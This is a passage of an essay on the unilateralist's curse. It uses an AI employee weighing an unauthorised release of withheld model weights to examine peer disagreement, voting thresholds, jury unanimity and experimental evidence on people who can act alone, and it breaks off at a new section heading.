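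The theorem applies even if the two people have seen different evidence. Suppose Ines puts the chance that a release would be good at 80%, and a colleague puts it at 30%. Each figure is a clue to what the person who gave it has seen. If they began with the same prior and are both rational, they cannot learn each other's figures, take them into account, and still openly hold 80% and 30%. So Ines cannot explain a lasting, open disagreement just by pointing out that she has seen things her colleague hasn't.

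*Agreeing to disagree politically* concludes from this that when people who reason by the rules of probability disagree about facts substantially, persistently and predictably, at least one of them must be giving their own judgment or experience too much weight. On this view, either Ines or her colleague is at fault, or both are, though the theorem does not identify which.

But people may start from different priors, and Bostrom and colleagues regard the assumption of identical priors as problematic. One insider may have come to AI from medicine and another from computer security, each with a different sense of how often new technologies go wrong. This might make their disagreement reasonable, but it gives Ines little reason to trust her own side. If she is optimistic because of her temperament or her first job, her optimism is not evidence about the model.

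Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that even a shared prior does not guarantee agreement. Aumann's proof also assumes that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both revise their beliefs by the standard rule of probability, that both learn only true things, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman relaxes these assumptions one at a time and constructs cases in which two people with a common prior know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Scientists who have debated a theory for decades and jurors who have sincerely discussed a verdict seem to be real examples, and it would be harsh to call them all irrational.

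Lederman's objection seems right for humans, so a lasting disagreement at an AI company does not prove that anyone has reasoned badly. But the discounting argument does not depend on Aumann's theorem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes that identical priors are sufficient but not necessary for its main result. An insider only needs to believe that her colleagues' judgments have some connection with the truth.

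### Whether to move towards one's peers

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates it with an example from David Christensen. Two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely.

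This is the equal weight view. It includes a condition called independence, which forbids dismissing a peer's opinion by appealing to the belief in dispute. The friend who got $43 may point out that the other has been drinking, but may not argue that the other must be wrong because the answer is $43. Ines would break this condition if she inferred from her colleagues' opposition to release that they did not understand how much good the model could do.

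Steadfast views, by contrast, allow people to keep their beliefs when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen argues that a person may have an insight they cannot put into words. Others argue that everyone has to rely on their own faculties, and may therefore trust them more than another person's. Thomas Kelly once argued that two peers' conflicting opinions cancel out, leaving each with the original evidence, but he later accepted that disagreement should sometimes move them. If two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, their disagreement need not mean that either has made a mistake.

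Jennifer Lackey takes an intermediate position. If a colleague sincerely denied that two and two make four, she would conclude that something was wrong with the colleague. In her view, people who have very strong grounds for a belief, and know that they are sober and sincere, may decide that a supposed peer isn't one. This seems unlikely to help an insider with a withheld model, because judging the model's effects means weighing uncertain benefits against uncertain harms, which is much less secure than arithmetic.

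Even most steadfast views offer less support to someone who is outnumbered. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, self-trust or private insight might break a tie between two people, but it seems too weak to support one person against many. Being outnumbered matters less, though, if the others all relied on the same safety report.

Moving towards one's peers' views also favours whatever the company has already decided. Someone who suspends judgment about whether a release would be good is still making a decision, because doing nothing keeps the model private. Ines and an equally reliable opponent might each move to 50%, and the model would stay private. The company's decision could be a mistake, but keeping the model private is the safer error for Ines because she can change her mind later.

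### Claims to better evidence

An insider may sometimes know more than her colleagues, for example because she ran the crucial test herself or found a fault in the one that persuaded the company to withhold the model. If the other fourteen insiders are discounting their own verdicts as they should, their combined inaction is only as strong a reason against release as one colleague's open opposition would be. An insider who is right 90% of the time can still be 75% confident after taking that inaction into account. If a bad release is no worse than a missed good one, she should release the model.

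Having different evidence from other people is much easier than having better evidence. In the fifteen-insider example, each person's judgment rests on evidence that nobody else has, which is why their errors are independent. An insider who says that the others haven't seen what she has seen is describing the situation that produces the curse, and they could say the same to her. Richard Feldman replied to van Inwagen that when two people each have private evidence, they are equally well placed unless one has a special reason to think theirs is superior. Ines may know the drug research in detail and the model's hacking abilities only from a summary, while a colleague in security may be in the opposite position. Each then has better evidence about part of V, but neither is clearly the better judge of the whole.

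An insider who has overestimated the value of a release is also especially likely to think that she has better evidence than her colleagues. Suppose she alone sees a misleading result that makes the model look safer than it is. The result raises her estimate, and because nobody else has seen it, it also gives her an explanation for their disagreement. To her, it looks just like a real discovery. Someone misled in the other direction has no reason to claim special knowledge, because that person agrees with the company and leaves the model alone. The most optimistic insider, who has probably overestimated V, will also find it hardest to understand why the others are holding back, and will naturally suspect that they are missing something.

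An insider can best check her verdict by showing the evidence to people who disagree. If the safety test was faulty, colleagues can repeat it, and the company may change its decision. If they examine the evidence and still disagree, she knows they aren't opposed merely because they haven't seen it. Some evidence is too sensitive to share widely, and some is a feel for the subject that takes years to acquire. An insider who relies on such evidence may be right, but she can't distinguish herself from a colleague who is equally sure and mistaken. If all fifteen insiders wrongly believed that they were right 90% of the time, everyone who favoured release would go ahead, and the chance of a bad release would return to 98.7%.

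## Deferring to a group and requiring consensus

An insider who shows her evidence to colleagues who disagree has begun deliberating with them. Ideal deliberation would make private discounting unnecessary. Suppose the fifteen insiders in the earlier example, each right three times in four, honestly told one another which way their evidence pointed. They could then follow the majority, which would be right more than 98% of the time.

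Deliberation is much harder when the question is whether to publish the weights without permission. An insider who asks her colleagues reveals that she is considering it. One of them may report her, the company may remove her access, and anyone who supports the idea has good reason to keep quiet. Ines can therefore find out what her colleagues think of releasing the model, but probably not what they think of her doing it alone.

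She is also likely to choose sympathetic people to ask. If the release would be bad, each colleague still has a 25% chance of wrongly favouring it, so asking three of them gives her a 58% chance of finding at least one ally. If the release would be good, the chance is 98%. Finding an ally is therefore only weak evidence that the release would be good, though it would probably feel like strong support. One benefit of asking colleagues is that someone who hears the plan can object while the weights are still private.

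### Keeping the opinion and giving up the decision

Bostrom and colleagues also consider leaving the decision to others whatever one believes, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought." Ines could keep believing that the company is wrong, and say so at every meeting, but she would not publish the weights. She would not have to estimate how many people have access or how good their judgment is, as she would if she were discounting. She also would not have to concede that she is probably mistaken.

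Almost any way of choosing a single decider would remove the curse. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which the tallest person able to act follows their own judgment and everyone else does nothing. With five insiders and V = −1, this rule would cut the chance of a release from 58% to 16%, because only one person's error could cause it. The rule offers no protection if the tallest person is biased or careless, and hardly anyone would accept it.

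Bostrom and colleagues then suggest three more serious norms. One is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so. Their example is a group of scientific journals that agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that could help people make biological weapons. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have worked if the journals kept to it. For an employee, the obvious institution is the company's procedure for deciding on releases.

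This norm is weak because the institution may be biased and may cover too few of the people who can act. If every country defers only to its own laws, the country that views a project most favourably will probably be the one to allow it. Similarly, even if every insider at an AI company defers to their employer, the company most in favour of releasing powerful models will release one first.

Where no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could meet to discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a norm under which everyone able to act promotes a majority vote among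 themselves, accepts the result, and encourages others to accept it.

### Imagining the vote

Under the third norm, people who cannot hold a vote should each act only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would be in favour. Ines would consider how her four colleagues would vote, and since all of them think the company is right to withhold the model, she would not release it.

The danger is that people overestimate how many others agree with them. Bostrom and colleagues accept this but think the norm would still help somewhat, provided the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic. If they don't, it may not help at all. In the fifteen-insider example, if everyone who favours release assumes that most of the others do too, they will all feel entitled to act, and the chance of a bad release will be 98.7%, the same as under the naive rule.

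An insider can make this mistake without vanity or wishful thinking. Suppose she favours release, judges that there is a 75% chance it would be good, and knows nothing about her colleagues' opinions. If release would be good, most of her colleagues will probably see that, so she should put the chance of a majority in favour at about 75%. Imagining a vote is useful only to someone who has other evidence about what colleagues think.

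Open letters give AI staff a little information about each other's views. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one in 2026 about limits on military AI, and according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, part of its purpose was to let staff at different companies know where the others stood. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. According to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

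Those figures are very weak evidence of what the people who didn't sign think, since they may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the statement. Even among those who signed, 267 of the first 1,134 withheld their names, according to the copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, although Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. If nearly a quarter of signatories prefer anonymity when their employer supports the statement, an insider can't expect to know what colleagues think about defying the employer.

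Imagining a vote among the staff with access is most useful as a reason not to release the model. If Ines expects to lose the vote, she should not publish the weights. If she expects to win, she has less need to act alone, because the majority could put its case to the company openly.

### Fifteen insiders under different rules

The table shows how often the fifteen insiders would make each kind of mistake under different rules. It assumes, as before, that they judge independently and honestly, and that good and bad releases are equally likely. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

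| Who must favour release | Bad model released | Good model not released |
|---|---|---|
| Any one insider | 98.7% | almost never |
| Any two insiders | 92% | almost never |
| One designated insider | 25% | 25% |
| Eight of fifteen (a majority) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Ten of fifteen | 0.08% | 15% |
| All fifteen | almost never | 98.7% |

Requiring two people to agree barely helps here, because on average nearly four of the fifteen will wrongly favour a bad release. A majority vote does much better than letting one designated insider decide, because it uses everyone's evidence. Requiring unanimity prevents almost every release, good or bad.

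According to a mailing-list post, *Unilateralist*, when people have graded estimates, private thresholds like those described earlier halve the losses from the curse, and a majority vote halves them again. Averaging everyone's estimates is only slightly better than voting.

However, a vote works only if people abide by it. If one of the fifteen votes but will publish whenever she favours release, whatever the result, the chance of a bad release rises from 1.7% to 26%. With three such people, it is about 58%. A company could therefore gain little from even well-run votes if a few people with access did not feel bound by the result.

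The figures for a majority also depend on the insiders judging independently. If all fifteen rely on the same safety report and have no other evidence, they will all be right or all be wrong, and every rule in the table will have the same 25% error rate as one insider. If this happens in one case in five and they judge independently in the rest, a majority will be wrong 6.4% of the time, and most of its mistakes will come from the shared report.

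### Why people may not vote honestly

Requiring unanimity can also fail because reasoning about the decisive case now favours release. An insider's vote against release changes the outcome only if all fourteen others have voted in favour, which suggests that she is mistaken and gives her a reason to vote in favour too. If others reason the same way, a vote in favour no longer shows that the voter thinks release would be good.

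Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, found that requiring juries to be unanimous can make them likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise as the jury grows. In the equilibrium for the fifteen insiders, people who oppose release still vote for it about 85% of the time. The group releases 18% of bad models and fails to release 43% of good ones. A simple majority rule makes both mistakes far less often.

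Few employees would knowingly approve a release they thought was harmful. But a reviewer with doubts might well sign the approval form because everyone else already has, and the effect would be much the same.

Jurors may vote sincerely if they can talk to each other or if a divided jury leads to a mistrial, and *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* finds that unanimity then performs better than any alternative. This seems reasonable for a group that pools its evidence, because people who know the same things and care about the same outcomes will usually vote the same way, whatever the rule. A company can also hold something like a retrial by running more tests and asking again. But requiring unanimity may not itself produce good discussion. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that it appears to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

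### When one mistake is much worse

The table treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but courts do not. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* notes that this makes it natural to require more votes for a conviction. The case for requiring more votes is at least as strong for releasing model weights, because nobody can undo a wrongful release.

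The right bar is easy to calculate for the fifteen insiders. Each vote for release multiplies the odds that it would be good by 3, and each vote against divides them by 3. If k insiders are in favour and 15 − k are against, the odds in favour are

3^(2k − 15) to 1.

The worse a wrongful release is compared with missing a good one, the higher these odds must be before the group should release the model. If a wrongful release is 100 times worse, the odds must exceed 100 to 1. Nine votes give odds of 27 to 1 and ten give 243 to 1, so the group should require at least ten of its fifteen members to agree. With the same stakes, requiring a simple majority would do more expected harm than never releasing anything. Requiring unanimity would be only slightly better than never releasing anything, and its expected losses would be more than four times those of the ten-vote rule.

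Unanimity is the best rule only if a wrongful release is more than about 1.6 million times as bad as a missed good one, because a vote of fourteen to one for release already gives odds of that size. If it is more than about 14 million times as bad, even fifteen votes would not be enough. Someone who thinks a release could end civilisation might accept such ratios, but should also doubt that fifteen colleagues' judgments are independent enough to justify odds of a million to one.

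The number of insiders who must agree also depends on how often withheld models would be good to release. If only one in ten would be, the votes have to outweigh initial odds of 9 to 1 against a release being good. With a wrongful release 100 times as bad, eleven insiders would have to agree.

### Requiring a second person

A less demanding safeguard requires any two people to agree before either can act. Its effect depends heavily on how many people are likely to be wrong. With 200 insiders and V = −3, requiring a second person to agree lowers the chance of a release from 24% to 3%. At V = −2, it lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

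At V = −3, the expected number of insiders who wrongly favour release is about 0.3, so two at once would be unusual. At V = −2, the expected number is between four and five, so an insider who wants to release the model can probably find another. The group would have to require ten people to agree to bring the risk below the 2.3% for a single insider acting alone. Correlated errors also weaken the safeguard. If the correlation between any two insiders' errors is 0.5, requiring two people to agree at V = −2 reduces the chance of a release from 47% to about 34%.

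These figures apply if the first person can look for a willing partner among all 199 others. They would be very different if the company chose the second person.

| Approval needed, with 200 insiders | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 24% |
| Any one of the other insiders | 94% | 3% |
| One assigned approver, different for each insider | 10% | 0.04% |
| The same approver for everyone | 2.3% | 0.03% |

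The approvers in the last two rows are outside the group of 200, and their judgment is as good as the insiders'. Assigning an approver works better than letting the insider choose one, because the insider cannot keep asking until someone says yes. Having one approver for everyone works best against moderately harmful releases, but everything then depends on that person's judgment, as it did with the tallest insider.

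### A voting rule for the planet

Economists have studied a similar problem in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. A country could cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites a cost of roughly eight billion dollars a year, low enough that many countries could pay it alone. He calls this a free-driver problem, because one country can impose its choice on everyone else, whereas a free rider leaves others to pay for something they all want. Without an agreement, the planet gets as much cooling as the keenest country wants, which is more than any other country wants.

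Weitzman proposes a world assembly in which countries vote in proportion to their populations. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, an increase in cooling should need three quarters of the votes. With a small increase, each person who already has too much cooling loses three units of welfare and each person who wants more gains one, so the increase does more good than harm only if those who want it outnumber the others by more than three to one. By the same reasoning, a quarter of the votes should be enough for a reduction.

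This rule resembles the higher bar for the fifteen insiders, but the reasoning is different. Weitzman's voters know what is best for themselves and disagree because they want different things, whereas the insiders want the same thing and disagree because some of them are mistaken. If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a missed good one, and the insiders judge independently, 103 votes out of 201 are enough to release the model, because a five-vote lead gives the same odds that release is right in a group of any size. Weitzman's rule would require about 99% of the votes, however large the group.

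A company setting a bar for agreement therefore needs to know what its staff disagree about. A modest majority of a large, independent group may be good evidence when the disagreement is about how many cyberattacks a model would enable, but Weitzman's more demanding rule seems fairer when it is about how much risk to impose on others.

Weitzman's rule would let a quarter of the voters reduce access to a model. That half of the rule is useless once the weights are public, because voters can't reduce access to them. The full rule could work for access through the company's own servers. A company might require broad agreement before offering a model to more customers, but let a small minority of reviewers restrict access again.

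Weitzman admits the proposal is probably naive. It assumes everyone's losses rise at the same steady rate, and it offers no good explanation of why a country would give up its freedom to act. An insider confident enough to defy four colleagues may likewise see little reason to be bound by their votes.

### Who should have a vote

The people with access to the weights are an obvious group to consult, and Bostrom and colleagues note that such a group has the advantage of often being easy to identify. But it may be a biased sample because, they argue, some people are unable to take an action only because they decided long ago that it would be bad and never acquired the means. At an AI company, a vote among those with access would include people eager to work on dangerous models but exclude people who had turned down such jobs.

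They also consider denying a vote to anyone who wouldn't abide by the result. Suppose five countries can each carry out a geoengineering project, and four agree to be bound by a vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead regardless. It seems unfair to let the fifth country influence the others without accepting the same limits, and excluding it would give countries a reason to comply. An insider who would publish the weights even after losing the vote has a similarly weak claim to take part.

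A vote of all staff would include more kinds of expertise and might differ from the leadership's decision. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, summarising a report by Axios in November 2026, says that staff at both companies accuse management of putting the technology race above safety. If so, a staff vote might lead a company to withhold more models. A board of directors is small enough to see confidential evidence and has the authority to decide, but it answers for the company's commercial success.

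People outside the group that can act may have the strongest moral claim to a say in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who can act, two of whom are in favour, while almost all of the millions of people affected are against. It would be odd to let the two prevail. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued when signing *Pacing the Frontier* that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should set the pace of AI progress, and that this is impossible if the public and policymakers lack information.

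Outsiders usually can't examine a withheld model, and telling them enough to judge it might be dangerous. Insiders could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the relevant facts, but insiders can hardly guess the opinions of fourteen colleagues, let alone those of millions of people. Elected governments are a more practical way to represent the public, but the division of responsibility between governments and laboratories is unsettled. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call on the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing development.

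The choice of voters can matter more than the voting rule. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes two letters published within days of each other in July 2026. In one, 235 companies defended open-weight models and warned against concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models. In the other, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to control the pace of AI development. The letters do not contradict each other, and OpenAI supported both, but the two groups of signatories would probably vote differently on whether to release a withheld model.

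### Colleagues who share a bias

An insider might object that her colleagues are the wrong people to defer to. They chose to work at an AI company, and many of them own shares in it that could lose value if the weights were published for free.

The objection justifies requiring fewer votes for release, but not acting on only one. Suppose half of the insiders who would otherwise favour an unauthorised release oppose it because of their shares. A vote against is then weaker evidence, so if the two mistakes are equally bad, four votes in favour out of fifteen are enough. Under that rule, the group releases 11% of bad models and fails to release 13% of good ones, so its biased members still do better together than one unbiased insider would alone. With a single vote in favour, the odds against release are still about 37 to 1.

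Self-selection may also work in the opposite direction. People who join AI companies may be unusually hopeful about what the technology can do, and the most optimistic member of an optimistic group is an especially poor person to make the decision. Ines also chose to work there, so she may share that optimism. If she distrusts her colleagues' motives, she has reason to want votes from people without shares or a career in AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that voting reduces a group's bias as long as its members' biases are at least partly independent, and outsiders' biases are more likely to be independent of the staff's. She could seek votes from regulators or outside scientists, whereas acting alone would leave her own bias unchecked.

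Unanimous agreement can be a sign of shared bias. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The rule makes sense if something may have biased the whole court. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a faulty test or commercial pressure has led all fifteen insiders to favour release regardless of the truth. A unanimous vote then supports release by only 2.3 to 1, which is weaker evidence than one independent insider's opinion. A vote of fourteen to one supports release by 1.6 million to 1, because the dissent shows that the insiders were free to disagree.

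A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* similarly argues that agreement counts for little when a majority takes its opinions from one guru, but for a lot when it comes from people who usually think differently. The commenter worries that pressure to conform will destroy this variety, and recommends thinking unilaterally but acting multilaterally. This advice is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, and is another reason to leave Ines free to argue with the company.

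### Whether institutions already contain the curse

The essay argues that society needs no additional principle of conformity, because loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone. A general rule of deference, it argues, would mostly slow progress. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says that people already understand the dangers there and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. This is less convincing for a new AI model, since informed people disagree about how dangerous it is.

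Armstrong makes a more careful case for relying on institutions. He doubts that a single city would start altering the global climate over the world's objections, even if it could afford to. Countries would negotiate, slowly and tediously, and would share information and compare estimates as they did. International negotiations therefore help with the unilateralist's curse, though nobody designed them to. Other institutions even benefit from individual overconfidence. An economy gains when many people start businesses, even though most new businesses may be bad bets for their founders.

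Armstrong makes exceptions because institutions learn mainly from past problems. In the 1920s governments were poorly equipped to regulate pollution, so nobody stopped companies from adding lead to petrol. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work by citing internal reviews and reviews by scientists with similar priorities. Such reviews suit ordinary research, but there was no reason to think they could deal with a small chance of catastrophe. Such catastrophes are so rare that people have to estimate the risk from theoretical models. Their estimates therefore differ more, which makes the curse stronger.

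Armstrong's exception for future AI did not extend to the AI of 2016. State laws have since begun to regulate AI, but a company that reviews its own model still relies largely on people with similar priorities and little experience of such releases. That is a good reason to bring outsiders into the decision. It does not justify an insider bypassing the review, because Armstrong advises people in poorly regulated areas to trust their own first judgment less.

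## What experiments show about people who can act alone

Armstrong's advice is hard to follow for someone who is confident and able to act. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested how cautious people are when several of them can each act alone. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847 more. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In the cases they studied, everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it. In one of their real examples, a single team synthesised and published the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon, but that made no difference once one team had published.

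Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. This is close to the naive rule, and it produces the curse. But people also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The second reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

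### A game with two boxes

In one of the games, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and everyone in the group wants to open the right one. The group must open B if at least one member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Opening A is like leaving a model on the company's servers, and opening B is like releasing it. Each member privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes. The clue has a strength from 51 to 100, which is the percentage chance that it is right. Each member also sets a threshold, the lowest strength at which they would act on a clue pointing to B.

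With three players, the best threshold is 75. Suppose the other two use it. Each leaves B closed 54.5% of the time if the prize is in B, and 93.5% of the time if it is in A. A clue of strength 75 favours B by odds of 3 to 1. But the third player's choice matters only if both others leave B closed, which multiplies the odds by (0.545/0.935)², or 0.34. That leaves odds of 1.02 to 1, so opening B is barely worthwhile. With a clue of strength 74, the odds would be 0.97 to 1, and the player should leave B closed.

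Kunal Baldava's computer model of this game is titled *Unilateralist*, like the mailing-list post quoted earlier. Baldava used a bell curve to approximate the thresholds that Lewis and colleagues' participants chose. For a one-cent prize, the curve's average is about 76 in a group of three and rises by only a fortieth of a point for each extra person. The table follows from those settings and the rules of the game. A "wrong opening" means the group opens B when the prize is in A.

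| People in the group | Average threshold chosen | Best threshold | Wrong openings, as people chose | Wrong openings, at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 21% | 18% |
| 5 | 76 | 83 | 32% | 14% |
| 10 | 76 | 90 | 54% | 10% |
| 50 | 77 | 97 | 97% | 6% |

So people are cautious, but their caution hardly depends on how many others could act. They demand much stronger evidence than the naive rule, which would have them open B on any clue that favoured it. In a group of three, their average threshold is almost exactly right. In a group of 50 they demand about the same, and somebody nearly always opens B. Counting both kinds of mistake, people who behave this way do best in groups of four or five, where they choose the wrong box about 19% of the time. In a group of 50 they choose it about half the time.

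Individual differences make this worse. Thresholds in Baldava's model have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so about one person in 30 would open B on the weakest clue in its favour. A group of 50 would probably include at least one such person. Even in a group of three, where the average threshold is right, this variation raises the share of wrong choices from 17% to 20%, because the least cautious member has the most influence on the result.

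According to Baldava, Lewis and colleagues suggest limiting how many people can act. This fits the table, because the safeguard works even if nobody changes their behaviour. Persuading people to adjust properly would achieve more in the game, where a group of 50 using the best threshold is wrong only about 4% of the time. But that result depends on some clues being almost certain to be right. If 50 people each wait for a clue of strength 97 or more, one of them will probably get one when the prize is in B. Evidence about what a released model would do is unlikely to be so conclusive. In the earlier example, where none of the fifteen insiders was more than 75% sure, 43% of bad releases went ahead even with perfect discounting.

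### Avoiding the blame

When the prize rises from one cent to a dollar, the average threshold in Baldava's model rises by a modest 4.4 points. Nothing in the logic of the game accounts for this, since the chance of finding the prize does not depend on its value. Lewis and colleagues' second tendency would explain it, because a mistake that costs everyone a dollar is more embarrassing than one that costs a cent.

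This extra caution helps small groups more than large ones. With three people, it reduces wrong openings from 21% to 16%, although the group also misses more prizes in B. With 50 people, wrong openings fall only from 97% to 93%. A dislike of blame makes each person somewhat less likely to act, but it doesn't increase with group size, whereas the best threshold does.

An insider with access to a withheld model would certainly know that the stakes were high, which is one of the two conditions under which Lewis and colleagues found that fear of responsibility helped. The other condition, that only a few people can act, depends on how the company controls access. If five people can copy the weights, their reluctance to take the blame might prevent many bad releases, but if 200 can, it would probably not be enough, even if all of them felt it strongly.

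People can also be held solely responsible only if they can be identified. An insider who expected to remain anonymous would escape other people's blame, though not their own regret. Company records of who copied a file could therefore strengthen both the restraint that comes from sole responsibility and the threat of punishment.

Acting with others may weaken this discomfort. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* describes an experiment on whether people use groups to protect themselves from the consequences of bad outcomes. The paper gives the example of a doctor who records a colleague's agreement with a diagnosis and is then better protected against both regret and a malpractice charge. It also mentions the intelligence analysts who believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and who still cite the consensus among agencies as their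 best excuse. Ines would gain similar protection by finding one colleague who agreed with her. Such agreement is weak evidence that a release would be good, as the earlier calculation showed, but it could remove some of the discomfort that had been holding her back.

### Why people miss what inaction reveals

The box game shows that people don't adjust enough, but not why. They may be eager to act, or may be overlooking what other people's choices reveal. Experiments on the winner's curse help separate these explanations.

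Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, review many of these experiments, including the takeover game, which Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985. A buyer makes one offer for a company, and the seller accepts or refuses. Only the seller knows what the company is worth, but it is always worth 50% more to the buyer. If its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the buyer should offer nothing. Suppose the buyer offers 37.5, given that the company is worth 50 to the seller and 75 to the buyer on average. The seller accepts only if the company is worth less than 37.5 to the seller. The companies the buyer gets are therefore worth an average of 18.75 to their sellers and about 28 to the buyer, who loses more than nine per purchase on average.

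Eagerness to win does not fully explain why buyers offer too much, because it would make them do so in every version of the game. Holt and Sherman showed in 1994 that changing the range of possible values could lead people to offer too much or too little. Suppose the company is worth between 50 and 110 to the seller. The best offer is now 100, because a higher offer attracts better companies as well as costing more. A buyer who ignores the first effect and treats every company as average will offer only 85. In another version, the same oversight leads to overbidding.

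People deciding about a model would likewise make different mistakes under different rules if they neglected what others know. If any insider can release the model, each would be too quick to do so, because they overlook what their colleagues' inaction implies. Team heads who can each block a release would instead block it too readily, because with five of them, each overlooks what the other four approvals imply.

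The seller in Holt and Sherman's experiment was a computer, and the buyers knew how it would decide, so their mistakes couldn't have come from misjudging another person's character or intelligence. Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which people bid against computer players that imitated the participants' own past behaviour. Its results count against the idea that bidders misjudge how their opponents act. Cohen and Li describe the mistake as a failure of inference, in which people can predict what others will do but choose their own action as if what others do were unrelated to the truth.

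One of their examples shows how this can reverse a decision. A project is good with probability ¾ and bad with probability ¼. Player 1 knows which it is and joins only if it is good. Player 2 doesn't know and must decide at the same time as Player 1 whether to join. If both join, Player 2 gains 1. If Player 2 joins alone, Player 2 loses 1 if the project is good and 5 if it is bad.

Since Player 1 stays out only when the project is bad, Player 2 will never be alone in a good one. Joining is therefore worth

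¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½,

and Player 2 should stay out. A player who makes the mistake that Cohen and Li describe also expects to be alone a quarter of the time, but imagines being alone in an average project. That would cost ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2, so joining seems to be worth

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = +¼.

Player 2 goes ahead. An insider can make the same mistake even when she knows her colleagues are likely to hold back. She may even count their inaction as a reason to act, since nobody else will release the model, without asking why they held back.

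Economists had usually modelled this mistake by assuming that people know how often others take each action. That assumption suits bidders with long experience, but such people have had many chances to notice their losses. Cohen and Li drop the assumption and ask which choices remain possible for people who neglect what others know, recognise that others do the same, and have not learned how the game is usually played. Applied to the takeover game, with a further condition that rules out choices nobody would make if every response were possible, their theory predicts errors in the directions that Holt and Sherman found. The corresponding theory for people who draw the right inferences is inconsistent with those results.

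An insider would publish a model's weights at most once, and so could not learn by practising. According to Cohen and Li, the winner's curse in laboratory auctions persists despite high stakes, public information and moderate experience, and fades only among very experienced bidders. Even then, what people have learned may not carry over to a new task. In a 1989 study by Dyer and colleagues, construction managers who bid for real contracts did no better in the laboratory than students. They had probably learned rules of thumb for their own trade and did not apply them to an unfamiliar task. Similarly, an AI researcher may judge experimental results very well and still not consider what fourteen colleagues' inaction implies.

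### Juries that do adjust

Jury experiments give a more hopeful result. In 2000 Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that people sometimes vote to convict against their own evidence when a conviction must be unanimous. *The Value of Consensus* (Puca, Saral and Sepe, 2023) reports that the experiment confirmed it.

Under such a rule, any juror can impose an acquittal alone, just as any player in the box game can impose box B. A juror who votes to convict despite evidence favouring acquittal is declining to use this power, which is a form of discounting. So people sometimes allow for the fact that one person can decide the outcome, at least in a simple game with two possible clues.

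This is consistent with the box-game results. Participants in that game also discounted, since they demanded clues much stronger than 51, but they hardly adjusted for group size. People can sense that they need good reasons to act alone without working out that they need better reasons in a group of 50 than in a group of three.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, also found that the theory of strategic voting predicted behaviour fairly well. But in some cases their results suggested a mixture of people who reasoned strategically and people who voted only on their own evidence. They warn that when one vote can decide the outcome, even a few people who depart from the theory can have a large effect. A company that relies on its staff to discount their own verdicts may therefore still face a substantial risk of release, even if most of them do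 so reasonably well.

### Objecting without blocking

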